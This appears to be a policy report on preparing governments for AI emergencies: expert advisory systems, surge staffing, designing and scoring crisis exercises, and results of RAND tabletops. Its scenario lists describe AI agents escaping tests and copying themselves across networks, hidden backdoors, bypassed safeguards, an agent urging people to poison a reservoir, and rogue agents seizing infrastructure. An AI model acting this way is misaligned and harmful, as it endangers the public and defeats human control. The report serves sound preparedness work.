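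| Who disagrees, and who has a stake in this? | "My colleague thinks a person is behind it. I own shares in the developer and she doesn't." | "All the experts agree." |

A poor answer doesn't mean the danger is false, because the person giving it may be frightened or new to the job. If most of the answers are poor, the official can ask for another briefing in an hour and meanwhile approve only steps that are easy to undo. An adviser who has seen the list could prepare smooth replies, so it helps to follow any answer with "How do you know?"

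### How scientists advise British ministers

The questions are useful only if someone competent is there to answer them. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) fills this role in many kinds of crisis, including the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the 2018 Salisbury poisoning and the COVID-19 pandemic. It has no permanent members. The crisis committee COBR activates it, but the government's chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary" meeting earlier. That option would suit AI emergencies, because the best time to act is often before any visible damage.

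The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) recommends that, for a known risk, the lead department and the Government Office for Science list the experts likely to take part in advance. They should pick the most appropriate people, even if others are easier to reach, and combine several disciplines and people from inside and outside government. They should avoid depending on any one expert, because that person may be ill or exhausted when the crisis comes. Some participants need high-level security vetting so they can read intelligence and agree with the intelligence staff on what the others may hear.

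This system depends on a department preparing the list, and in an AI emergency it may be unclear which department leads. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended a central register of experts willing to advise in a broad range of emergencies. If the register included AI specialists, officials could find them without first deciding which department leads.

SAGE's advice is supposed to include how many of the experts agree, why the others don't, how confident they are, and why they aren't more certain. In an AI emergency, such advice might read, "Most of us think the agent is confined to one data centre. Two of us doubt it, because the logs stop at 3 a.m. The network company can settle this by six." This would help a minister much more than "we have moderate confidence".

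One person, usually the chief scientific adviser, then represents the group to ministers. Under the guidance, this person must be able to explain the full range of views, including those from other specialities. Ministers therefore don't have to settle disagreements between scientists, but a minority view can get lost if the adviser summarises it badly. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that SAGE's "consensus" does not require anyone to suppress dissent, and cites participants who described a robust process. Those participants can describe the discussions they attended, but they are less useful as evidence about views that were never raised there. For AI, dissenters could write their own paragraph for the adviser to read out unedited.

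The pandemic also showed that this kind of advice cannot make up for missing information. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the inquiry found the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March 2020. The scientists did not advise a change of policy, because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Advisers on AI could easily be in the same position if the developer had not shared its logs.

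Ministers also said they were "following the science" so often that the BBC called it a mantra. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, later admitted that the scientists had been wrong to think they could precisely control the epidemic's course. Scientists can describe the harm that might follow if a hospital loses its AI system, but a minister has to decide whether to accept it.

Departments can also fail to ask for specialist advice. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020) describes how the Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out, a restaurant discount scheme, without consulting the government's leading epidemiologists. Reports later associated the scheme with more infections. A plan for AI emergencies should therefore list the decisions that need a specialist's opinion before officials act, such as restarting a system they have just shut down.

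### Nuclear experts who can leave within hours

SAGE's guidance acknowledges that eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly. The United States learned this in 1974, when someone threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless he received $200,000. Government scientists rushed to a nearby airbase, but missed flights and faulty equipment kept them from entering the city. The threat was a hoax, but WGCU News' *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024) reports that President Ford was appalled, and that six months later the government created what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST).

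Members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) mostly have other government jobs and already hold security clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the team, recruits them from its laboratories, plants and other sites. NEST's regional teams can be ready to leave within two hours during working hours and within four at other times, according to a NEST briefing (2026).

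The experts advise the agency in charge rather than take over. An older NNSA fact sheet describes an advisory team that travels with the FBI's emergency team and includes a senior energy official to coordinate with that agency, so a non-specialist running the response knows whom to ask. NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* also describes a programme that trains and equips FBI teams in American cities to deal with a nuclear device themselves, which saves time when the scientists are far away.

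NEST gets regular practice because false alarms are common. Its head told WGCU News that roughly every week, it either sends a team to an unexplained event or gets a question from a local responder. One team investigated a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park, which turned out to be urine from someone who had recently had a medical scan. An AI team could use its false alarms for practice too, and to get to know the companies' engineers and the officials it would later have to brief.

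The comparison is weaker on uncertainty. In a radiological emergency, federal experts collect the measurements and give the lead agency a single set of checked data. No instrument can measure what an AI agent will do next, so AI advisers would need both NEST's speed and SAGE's way of reporting disagreement. NEST can also draw on government laboratories, but most AI experts work outside them.

### Could the United States call up AI experts in time?

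The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by an American think tank, concludes that the government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no fast way to bring in others. The study describes seven possible crises over the next two to five years:

1. A model works out military secrets from public information.
2. A military warning system raises unsupported alarms and bypasses the required human check.
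3. A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system used in critical infrastructure.
4. An American cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself onto other networks.
5. Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish its weights.
6. Somebody gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
7. A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it into a reservoir.

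The researchers asked practitioners to suggest crises and listed only those in which AI specialists could help substantially, so the list can't show how often such specialists would make the difference. It is better evidence that no small permanent team would be enough, because the crises require very different skills, from tracing contaminated data to shutting down hardware. The interviewees also stressed that very few people have deep knowledge of both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and that specialists from two fields need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common language.

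The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had just over 20 staff when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote the study. Bringing in outsiders takes months:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Hiring, even by the faster routes | Three to six months |
| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence | At least six months, often a year or more |
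| Getting another agency to accept an existing clearance | Weeks or months |
| Setting up computers, building passes and accounts | A few weeks |

Some of these delays are avoidable. One hiring rule for critical needs could conceivably bring people in within days or a couple of weeks, although the appointments last at most 60 days a year. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict their holders so tightly that the clearances are of little use. A president could probably speed up some of the steps in a real emergency, but investigators would still have to interview a candidate's family, colleagues and neighbours.

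The institute's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would keep their jobs in companies, universities and nonprofits, get security clearances in advance, and serve for up to 130 days a year. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, to learn the chain of command and get to know each other. The institute compares several possible homes for the corps, including the White House and the Department of Energy. Some researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join if the Department of Homeland Security ran it.

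This would help more with getting experts quickly than with getting enough of them. Only American citizens can get full clearances, and most people in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born abroad. Britain's clearance process can also exclude experts who have not lived there long, Wallich told GovInsider. Employers may also refuse to release people they suddenly need themselves. If 60 of 100 reservists worked for AI companies and all those companies were under attack, the government might be left with 40.

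Agencies could take cheaper steps sooner. They could list the AI specialists they already employ and check which existing contracts would let them redirect a contractor's staff in a crisis. They could also put experts on retainer, arrange their security clearances in advance and pay only for the hours they work. The institute thinks agencies could make meaningful progress within months, without new laws.

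### When the expert works for the company

Most people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer or a rival, and many own shares in their employer or have a right to future ones. An engineer might lose money by advising the government to stop her employer's model, while a rival's engineer has an incentive to give that advice because the pause could help his company catch up.

American law forbids federal employees to take part in a matter that directly affects their own finances or those of their outside employer. Selling the shares would remove part of the conflict, but few people would do that for two weeks of government work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests several remedies:

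- Temporary experts could become "special government employees", who can keep their company salary and face somewhat looser rules. The ban on matters affecting their own finances still applies.
- "Ethical walls" could keep an expert away from particular information or decisions.
- An agency could waive a rule in a specific case. This takes time, so its lawyers should prepare beforehand.
- The government could use contractors, to whom most of the personal rules don't apply. It would need employees of its own who can judge the contractors' advice.

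The first and last of these do more to remove legal obstacles than to remove the conflict of interest, because a contractor's shares lose value just as fast as an employee's. The institute argues that the danger is limited because visiting experts would work briefly and mainly on technical tasks. This argument is convincing for repairs but much less so for the first diagnosis. Determining whether an agent has escaped or merely malfunctioned is a technical task, but the answer may decide whether the government stops a company's main product.

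Dividing the work would be safer. The developer's staff should explain the logs and carry out the shutdown, because nobody else can do it as quickly. People without a stake in the company or its rivals should advise on whether the shutdown is necessary and when it can end. Good places to find them include national laboratories, universities and federally funded research centres. Nonprofit evaluators can help too, but those who work inside a company may depend on it for continued access. If the only available expert has a conflict of interest, the official should still listen, but should know about the conflict before hearing the advice.

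### Does training officials work?

Wasil and colleagues recommend briefings, hearings and training for national security officials as well as Congress. Wallich told GovInsider that training he developed with a colleague at the AI Security Institute has reached more than 400 civil servants, and that demand is high. This shows that officials want to learn about frontier AI, but not whether those trained would now recognise a warning of danger, or whether they include the people who would receive one at night.

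A government could find out fairly cheaply whether a course works. If more officials apply than the course can take, the organisers could draw lots for the first places and give everyone the same set of invented warnings a month after the first group finishes. If half of the untrained officials and 70% of the trained ones pass on a genuine warning, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The warnings should include plenty of false alarms, because otherwise a course that taught people to escalate everything would get a perfect score. Exercises can also train officials, and they add the time pressure that a written test lacks.

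## How is an exercise for an AI emergency designed and scored?

American emergency managers design their exercises with a common method, set out in FEMA's manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA reviews the manual every six years or as needed, so a new edition may be due, but in June 2026 the agency proposed to keep using the program's existing forms, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The method suits any hazard, and an AI exercise can follow nearly all of it. It needs a few additions, mainly because an AI, unlike a flood, might be able to read the responders' email.

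### Seven types of exercise

FEMA divides exercises into two groups. In discussion-based exercises, people talk about plans and decisions. In operations-based exercises, they carry out at least part of the response, such as making the phone calls, in real time. The table shows what each type could reveal about a plan for responding to the theft of model weights.

| Type | What happens | Question it can answer |
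|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Experts present the plan and participants mostly listen | Do officials know what they would have to do? |
| Workshop | A group writes or agrees on something | Can the developer and the government agree on who blocks the traffic, and how fast? |
| Tabletop | Players talk through their decisions in a fictional emergency | Would they decide as the plan expects, and does the plan leave out any decision? |
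| Game | Teams make moves under set rules and face the consequences | How might the thief react if the government disrupts its computers? |
| Drill | Staff carry out a single procedure | Can the duty officer reach the people on the contact list within 30 minutes? |
| Functional exercise | Staff follow the real procedures in real time, but usually only simulate moving people and equipment | Do the phone calls, the backup line and the first briefing still work when they all happen at once? |
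| Full-scale exercise | Several organisations respond with real people and equipment | Can engineers isolate the servers in a real data centre? |

Planners can easily choose the wrong type of exercise. When a player in a tabletop says "I would call the developer," nobody learns whether the number works. A drill can test the number, but not whether the person who answers would make a good decision. A drill also needs a clear procedure and a standard to measure against, so a government without a plan can't start with a drill.

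Cybersecurity teams often train on cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes tabletop exercises as much more lightweight and also relevant to less technical jobs. A tabletop is therefore the better choice for a minister, but engineers would need a range to find out whether an AI agent could get from one network to another.

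### From objectives to injects

Planners should choose the objectives before they write the scenario. FEMA wants each objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff have to issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. An AI objective could be that, within ten minutes of an alarm, the developer's night engineer blocks all outgoing traffic from the systems that hold the model weights. "Improve awareness of AI risks" is a poor objective because nobody could say afterwards whether the players had achieved it.

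The scenario then has to give players a chance to meet the objectives, or to fail. FEMA asks for one that is plausible, realistic and challenging. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies share the loss scenarios from their safety analyses with governments, which could use them in tabletop exercises. These scenarios would probably include faults that no official would think of, although a company might leave out the most embarrassing ones. Some companies already have other material to offer from the industry's preparations for the worst case, which Curi (2026) reports on in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

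Players in a discussion-based exercise get a situation manual, which contains the background they need. CISA's *Tabletop Exercise Package Information Technology Sector* (2024) includes a 16-page template for one, with blanks for the organisation's name, the exercise title and the date. It has the sharing label TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may read it. For the theft exercise described below, planners could fill in the same fields like this:

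| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Exercise title | Exercise Harbour |
| Date | 12 March 2027 |
| Sharing label | TLP:RED, for the people in the room only |

The exercise staff work from the master scenario events list, which contains every inject in order, along with the response that planners expect. Players must not see it, so the people who write it normally don't play. FEMA describes up to five planning meetings. The first is for agreeing on the objectives, and the last is a final review, after which nobody should make major changes. A small exercise can combine the first two meetings.

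AI tools can do some of the writing. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that they were useful for keeping a character's emails in the same voice, producing variants of an inject and finding gaps in a scenario, but did not replace judgement about what the trainees needed to learn. Planners should avoid pasting a secret scenario into a chatbot whose developer will take part in the exercise.

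### What an AI exercise needs in addition

An AI exercise should have a technical expert as referee, because players are less likely to know what an AI system can do than what an earthquake can do. Somebody will ask whether a thief could run a stolen model on ten chips, or whether an AI agent could have read a particular email, and the government's next step may depend on the answer. FEMA's manual includes a "ground truth advisor", who keeps the details of the scenario consistent. The technical expert should fill this role and also rule on questions that nobody foresaw.

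The referee should write down the AI system's abilities and limits beforehand, so that players don't suspect the referee of making up answers to suit the story. An expert referee who believes that AI can get around any defence could make every response fail, and the players would learn only what the referee already thought. Where specialists disagree, the referee could set the odds of each outcome in advance and roll a die.

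Exercises need players from the companies, because officials can't test a plan that depends on a developer if another official plays the developer and agrees to everything. CISA says its first AI tabletop, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia were among the companies that took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not publish the scenario, which is normal for a tabletop and probably makes companies more willing to take part.

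A company may not want to reveal its weaknesses in front of rivals and regulators, so planners can invent a developer and have engineers from real ones play its staff. If no company will take part, the exercise staff have to play the developer, and they should make it about as slow and defensive as a real company acting on legal advice.

An exercise can show whether a meeting is too slow to stop a theft only if the scenario continues while the players talk, with new events (injects) arriving whether or not they are ready. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND tabletop for 10 to 16 players, who act as senior members of the US National Security Council. An expert briefs them twice, and about a week passes in the story between the two briefings. That format works well for strategic choices, but it can't show whether the players would decide in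 time.

A later inject can also remove an option that the players were relying on. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals exploit a model that the government has backed. The second half adds an equally capable open-weight model from a competitor, and the government loses the leverage it had.

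The early evidence in an exercise should fit at least two explanations. In RAND's scenario, the players first hear about a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody can tell them who is responsible. They learn only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The exercise's title shouldn't reveal the answer, so the invitation to an exercise about a theft might just say "Exercise Harbour". Some of the alarms should also be false, as in the written test for officials.

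**Some exercises should include tools that players can't trust.** In an AI emergency, an intruder might read the group chat or send messages in an official's name, and the exercise staff can do the same. FEMA wants exercise messages to be clearly marked, because a realistic report of a stolen model could otherwise set off a real response. The staff can mark every message "EXERCISE" and send the fake ones only through a chat group set up for the day.

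### A three-hour tabletop on a suspected theft

The illustrative exercise below tests the two-page annex for stolen weights from an earlier example. The annex requires the developer to block outgoing traffic within ten minutes of its own alarm. IAPS considers most frontier companies' security too weak for the risks their models pose, so the threat is plausible.

The exercise has 14 players. Nine represent the government: the duty officer, the national cyber director, the deputies from the FBI and the NSA, CISA, the State Department, an intelligence agency, the president's chief of staff and a press officer. The other five are the developer's night engineer, security chief and lawyer, a cloud provider and a network company. Six more people run it: a facilitator, the referee, someone to deliver the injects, two evaluators and a note-taker.

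After a 15-minute introduction, the players get 20 minutes for each inject.

| Room clock | Scenario time | Inject | Decision it should force | Part of the plan it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | Friday, 11:40 p.m. | An alarm tells the developer's engineer that 60 gigabytes have left the weight servers in 12 days. Blocking the traffic would also cut off customers. | Block now, or investigate first? | The trigger and the ten-minute rule |
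| 0:35 | Midnight | A man phones the duty officer, says he is the developer's security chief, and asks what the government knows. | Answer him, or call back on the listed number? | The call-back |
| 0:55 | Saturday, 12:20 a.m. | The cyber director doesn't answer. A chat message in the director's name tells everyone to wait. | Who is in charge, and can anyone trust the chat? | Deputies and the backup phone line |
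| 1:15 | 6 a.m. | The developer's lawyer blames a faulty backup. The cloud provider's records show that the data went to a rented server abroad. | False alarm, possible theft or confirmed theft? | The check against an independent source |
| 1:35 | 2 p.m. | An analyst suspects a foreign state, with low confidence. A newspaper will name that state in 30 minutes, and nobody can reach the president. | What can the government say publicly? | The public message and the decisions only the president may take |
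| 1:55 | The next Friday, 10 a.m. | The developer has closed the route and wants to stop. A cloud provider has found a customer who may be running the model. | Stand down, or continue? | The conditions for standing down |

Play ends at 2:15. The players then have half an hour to discuss how it went, and 15 minutes to fill in feedback forms.

Only the staff know what is really happening. The full model is 1,000 gigabytes, and the thief already has 60 when the alarm sounds. After the alarm, the thief copies the rest at one gigabit per second, or 75 gigabytes every ten minutes. The scenario runs in real time for the first hour of play, so the referee can calculate how much more the thief copies during any delay. If the developer blocks the traffic after ten minutes, the thief has only 135 gigabytes. After an hour the thief has 510 gigabytes, and after about two hours and five minutes the whole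 model.

The later injects have to work whatever the developer does, and they do because the players don't know how much the thief has. In the last inject, the referee looks up how quickly the developer acted in the first inject to decide whether the suspicious customer has the stolen model.

FEMA's manual lists ten fields for each entry in the events list. The entry for the missing cyber director might look like this:

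| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 3 |
| Scenario time | Saturday, 12:20 a.m. |
| Event type | Inject |
| Mode | Exercise chat group |
| From | Exercise staff, posing as the national cyber director |
| To | All government players |
| Message | "EXERCISE. Stuck in a meeting. Nobody do anything until I'm back at 7." |
| Expected response | The FBI deputy takes charge within ten minutes and moves everyone to the backup phone line |
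| Objective | Keep someone in command when the lead official is missing and the chat may be compromised |
| Notes | Send the player acting as cyber director out for coffee at 0:50. Record who first questions the message, and when. |

Planners can also prepare a contingency inject, which the staff use only if players miss something important. For example, if nobody has questioned the message after ten minutes, the night engineer could ask why it came from a new account. Evaluators should record that players needed this hint. If players act earlier than expected, the staff should note the time and let them carry on.

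### From notes to an improvement plan

The evaluators work from an evaluation guide, which lists the tasks that matter and a target for each. In FEMA's method, a target specifies the task, its size and the time allowed. For the first inject, the target is to block outgoing traffic from every system that holds the weights within ten minutes. A tabletop can show whether the engineer would choose to do this, but a drill is needed to test whether she could do it in ten minutes.

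Evaluators should report each decision in a tabletop separately, with the time it took and the consequences it would have had, instead of giving one overall score. A team could handle five of the six injects perfectly, score 83%, and still lose the whole model because the developer had not finished investigating the alarm by 6 a.m.

Immediately after the exercise, the players discuss it in what FEMA calls a hotwash. The staff then hold their own debrief, compare what happened with what the plan expected, and look for the cause of each difference. Suppose the FBI deputy took 18 minutes to take charge instead of ten. She waited because she believed the chat message that contradicted the ten-minute rule, and she believed it because the plan doesn't say what to do about such a message. Telling her to be quicker would not fix that, so the plan needs a sentence saying that only a voice call from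 the director can stop the deputy from taking over.

The after-action report records such findings, both good and bad. FEMA recommends that the participating organisations meet to agree on the findings and give each corrective action an owner and a deadline. The actions go into the improvement plan, and somebody tracks them until they are done. Under the annex, the plan is due for review within 14 days of the exercise, so the new sentence should be in place by 26 March.

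People will say more in the hotwash, the discussion right after the exercise, if they don't expect blame. FEMA wants players to know that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". For the same reason, the report can refer to "the first deputy" instead of naming her, though in a small group everyone will know who it was.

### Scoring a drill

A drill is easier to score. Suppose the duty officer has 30 minutes to reach 40 contacts at 2 a.m. FEMA lets each organisation set its own target, and this one has chosen 90%, or 36 people. One person spending five minutes on each call would reach only six, so the office needs either an automatic message that people confirm or at least seven callers to get through all 40 calls.

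It uses a message, and 26 of the 40 people (65%) confirm in time, ten short of the target. The next day, staff find out why the other 14 did not and write the improvement plan. All the details are invented.

| Problem | People missed | Corrective action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 6 | Correct the entries, then check the whole list every month | The duty office's planning officer | 11 May |
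| The message looked like a scam | 3 | Agree on one sending number and have every contact save it | The duty office's communications officer | 18 May |
| Asleep, with the phone on silent | 5 | Name a deputy and let the number ring through at night | Each contact's own organisation | 25 May |

The breakdown is more useful than the 65% because it shows what the office has to fix. Correcting the six wrong numbers would raise the total to at most 32 people, or 80%. Fixing the message that looked like a scam would add three more, for a total of 35, which is one short of the target. To meet it, the office also has to reach at least one of the people who slept through the message.

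The office repeats the drill without notice late on Saturday, 5 June. The second drill should be at a different time from the first because people who answer on a weekday night may be away at the weekend. If 37 people confirm, the office can close the corrective actions, but if 33 do, it has to find out who still hasn't confirmed and why.

The result of a single retest depends heavily on chance. If each contact independently has a 90% chance of answering, the office will still miss its target in about 37% of drills. If the chance is only 80%, it will still meet the target in about 8% of drills. The office should therefore repeat the drill several times and combine the results.

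The office could also meet the 90% target while failing to reach four people, and those four could be the ones who can switch off a model. It needs a second target for these people, which is to reach at least one of them at every leading developer, every time.

### A programme for one year

FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, each building on earlier ones. For the theft plan, a seminar would explain the annex, the tabletop would test its decisions, and the drill would test its contact list. A functional exercise would then test the corrected parts together.

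Few published figures exist for the cost of an exercise, and FEMA's manual gives none. The closest official figure is for paperwork. FEMA's notice in the Federal Register estimates that state, local and tribal governments spend 14,458 hours and $1,281,412 a year on 471 responses, which include after-action reports, preparedness plans and requests for exercise support. That is about 31 hours and $2,700 per response.

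Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* gives two to five hours for a seminar and four to eight for a tabletop, so three hours is short for a tabletop. RAND's tabletops take only two hours. Girven says RAND's team has run 52 of them, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. That is about 27 hours per exercise, or 13 to 14 players for two hours each. At $89 an hour, the players' time would cost about $2,400 per exercise.

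The table uses the same hourly rate for the theft programme. The numbers of people and hours are estimates, and the hours include preparation and reports.

| 2027 | Exercise | People | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Two-hour seminar | 30 | 90 | $8,000 |
| March | Three-hour tabletop | 20 | 240 | $21,000 |
| May and June | Contact drill and retest | 42 each time | 40 | $3,500 |
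| October | Eight-hour functional exercise | 60 | 1,140 | $101,000 |

The total is about $134,000. Venues, travel and secure phones would add to it, and an AI company's engineers cost far more than $89 an hour. Some staff would also need training. FEMA runs courses in designing, controlling and evaluating exercises, some of them online.

The functional exercise takes most of the money because it needs far more people and preparation. The real duty officer would work from their usual office, while exercise staff in another room play the president, foreign governments and journalists. The developer's engineers would block traffic on a test network. If a real emergency began, the exercise would have to stop, so the planners should agree beforehand on who can stop it and how everyone will find out.

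A full-scale exercise can wait for a later year. It needs more support than any other type, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, and disconnecting part of a working data centre could interrupt service to real customers. A government that already has a contact list but can't afford the whole programme should probably start with the drill. It costs less than $2,000 and could show within half an hour that the duty officer can't reach the people the plan depends on.

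## What have AI emergency exercises found so far?

Nearly all AI emergency exercises with published results are tabletops, so they show only what people say they would decide. Excluding companies' private sessions, RAND organised or co-organised at least 23 of the 29 covered here, so most of the evidence comes from one organisation using one method.

### The Robot Insurgency

RAND calls its main series of exercises Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do every intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition. The players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which recommends a course of action to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Nobody has to prepare, and RAND limited each session to two hours so it could repeat each scenario with many groups.

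In the Robot Insurgency scenario, an unexplained cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players' options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against a state suspected of the attack.

In the second turn, the players learn that AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

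RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the results on 22 October. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those officials made up the entire fourth group. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, so its choices are weak evidence of what a president's advisers would do. RAND also looked for officials who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, while some of those involved in a real crisis would know much less about it.

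### What the players chose

The players' first decisions depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

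The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive measures. That is understandable, but it means a government could do more damage to its own country when it knows little about the attack.

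In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, had separately studied the nuclear version of these weapons and concluded that it was unlikely to be reliable or effective. A group with two hours and no plan can easily spend part of it on an option a specialist would have ruled out beforehand.

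Players disagreed most sharply about what ordinary people should do, a question two of the groups discussed at length. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery and could make the crisis worse. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a clear public message either way.

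### The gaps that recurred

All four groups wanted to shut down some machines and leave others running, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how much harm a shutdown would do. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the products. Two of the groups discussed what such switches would involve and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

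The players had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure either, so they started with the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security classifies as critical. That list covers whole industries, so officials can't use it to decide which pumping station to disconnect in an emergency. Planners could fill this gap beforehand with fairly little effort by asking each utility which of its systems it can run by hand.

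Players in every run also wanted a way to analyse an AI model quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to China about rogue AI. They wanted to know the attacker's origin and whether it had acted by accident or on purpose. Many noted that most people with the necessary AI expertise work for private companies.

Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, although all four had recommended responses that required constant contact with companies, allies and the public. This may be the most useful result for a planner, because most groups appear to have overlooked the problem, whereas most of the other findings are things the players asked for. It is a good reason to include a backup phone line in a plan.

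### How the design shaped the results

The exercise's design made some of these findings almost certain. RAND hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so attribution was bound to matter. RAND also set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks the players wanted, and gave them no playbook. The players therefore lacked a plan partly because of the design, although the real government had no complete public plan either.

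Note-takers recorded what the players asked for and what their discussion implied they needed. RAND's analysts then decided which points mattered most. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but the analysts' own views could have shaped the summary, and readers cannot check it against a transcript. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

When a point came up in all four exercises, that is only limited evidence that most groups would raise it. If half of all possible groups would raise a point, four groups chosen at random would all raise it about one time in 16. The results are more useful as a list of questions for planners than as a measure of how unprepared the United States is.

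Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with some of the gaps filled. Future players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or get a written playbook to criticise. This would be a much better test, because the researchers could see whether having the missing capability changed anyone's decision. The published results of the first four runs do not include any change to a government plan.

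### Two more American scenarios

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, the players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to develop AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. The scenario includes no attack. RAND ran it six times and published the results in October 2025.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules. Some also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. That might help a company make progress, but it would also make its systems a more attractive target for the foreign intelligence services in the theft scenario.

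Players disagreed mainly over China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those who worried most about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a faster response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. All the players had to judge technical claims about China's timetable and the company's system, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly.

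RAND ran its Viral Uplift scenario in ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, and published the results in April 2026. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI had only made biological threats worse or had fundamentally changed them, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

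According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen, Del Castello and colleagues, 2026), these players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. A health agency would want this without AI too, which supports covering some AI emergencies in an annex to an existing plan. But the scenario may have favoured that answer, because restricting the model can no longer prevent the outbreak once the virus is spreading, so players turn to detection. A session that began a month before the model's release might have produced different priorities.

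The three American reports cover 20 sessions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations in total, so these sessions are at most a tenth of them. Girven has named another scenario, Cyber Surprise, and the researchers intend to look for patterns across scenarios. Until they publish more, outsiders can't tell whether the reported sessions were typical.

### Senior officials in three European countries

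RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to run sessions using the same method. They held one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France and published the results on 1 July 2026. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Every player worked in government, so these sessions are probably better evidence of how governments would behave than the American sessions, which had mixed groups.

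In the crisis, criminals exploit FlowGPT, the fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The government has also funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging an important national asset. Once an open-weight competitor appears in the second turn, pressuring the company no longer solves the problem.

Shamir and colleagues found that officials spent time debating what kind of event they faced instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. The officials also couldn't independently assess the model's risks, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. National agencies hadn't assessed how exposed critical systems were, so the officials couldn't work out which to protect first.

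The players found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They were less sure whom to share intelligence with. Sharing it only with close allies would limit leaks, but sharing it widely, even with possible adversaries, might stop more attacks. They also needed international cooperation, but negotiating it during the crisis took too long.

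One proposal from these sessions is that a government that funds an AI company or buys its products could make access to safety information a condition of the funding or contract. This would not require new emergency powers. It would work well for a national champion that depends on public contracts, but would do little about a foreign company or the anonymous users of an open-weight model.

The table compares the four scenarios.

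| Scenario and sessions | First turn | Second turn | Main dispute or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four | Unknown attackers take over machines and infrastructure | Rogue AI agents are responsible and have spread worldwide | Whom to suspect, and what civilians should do |
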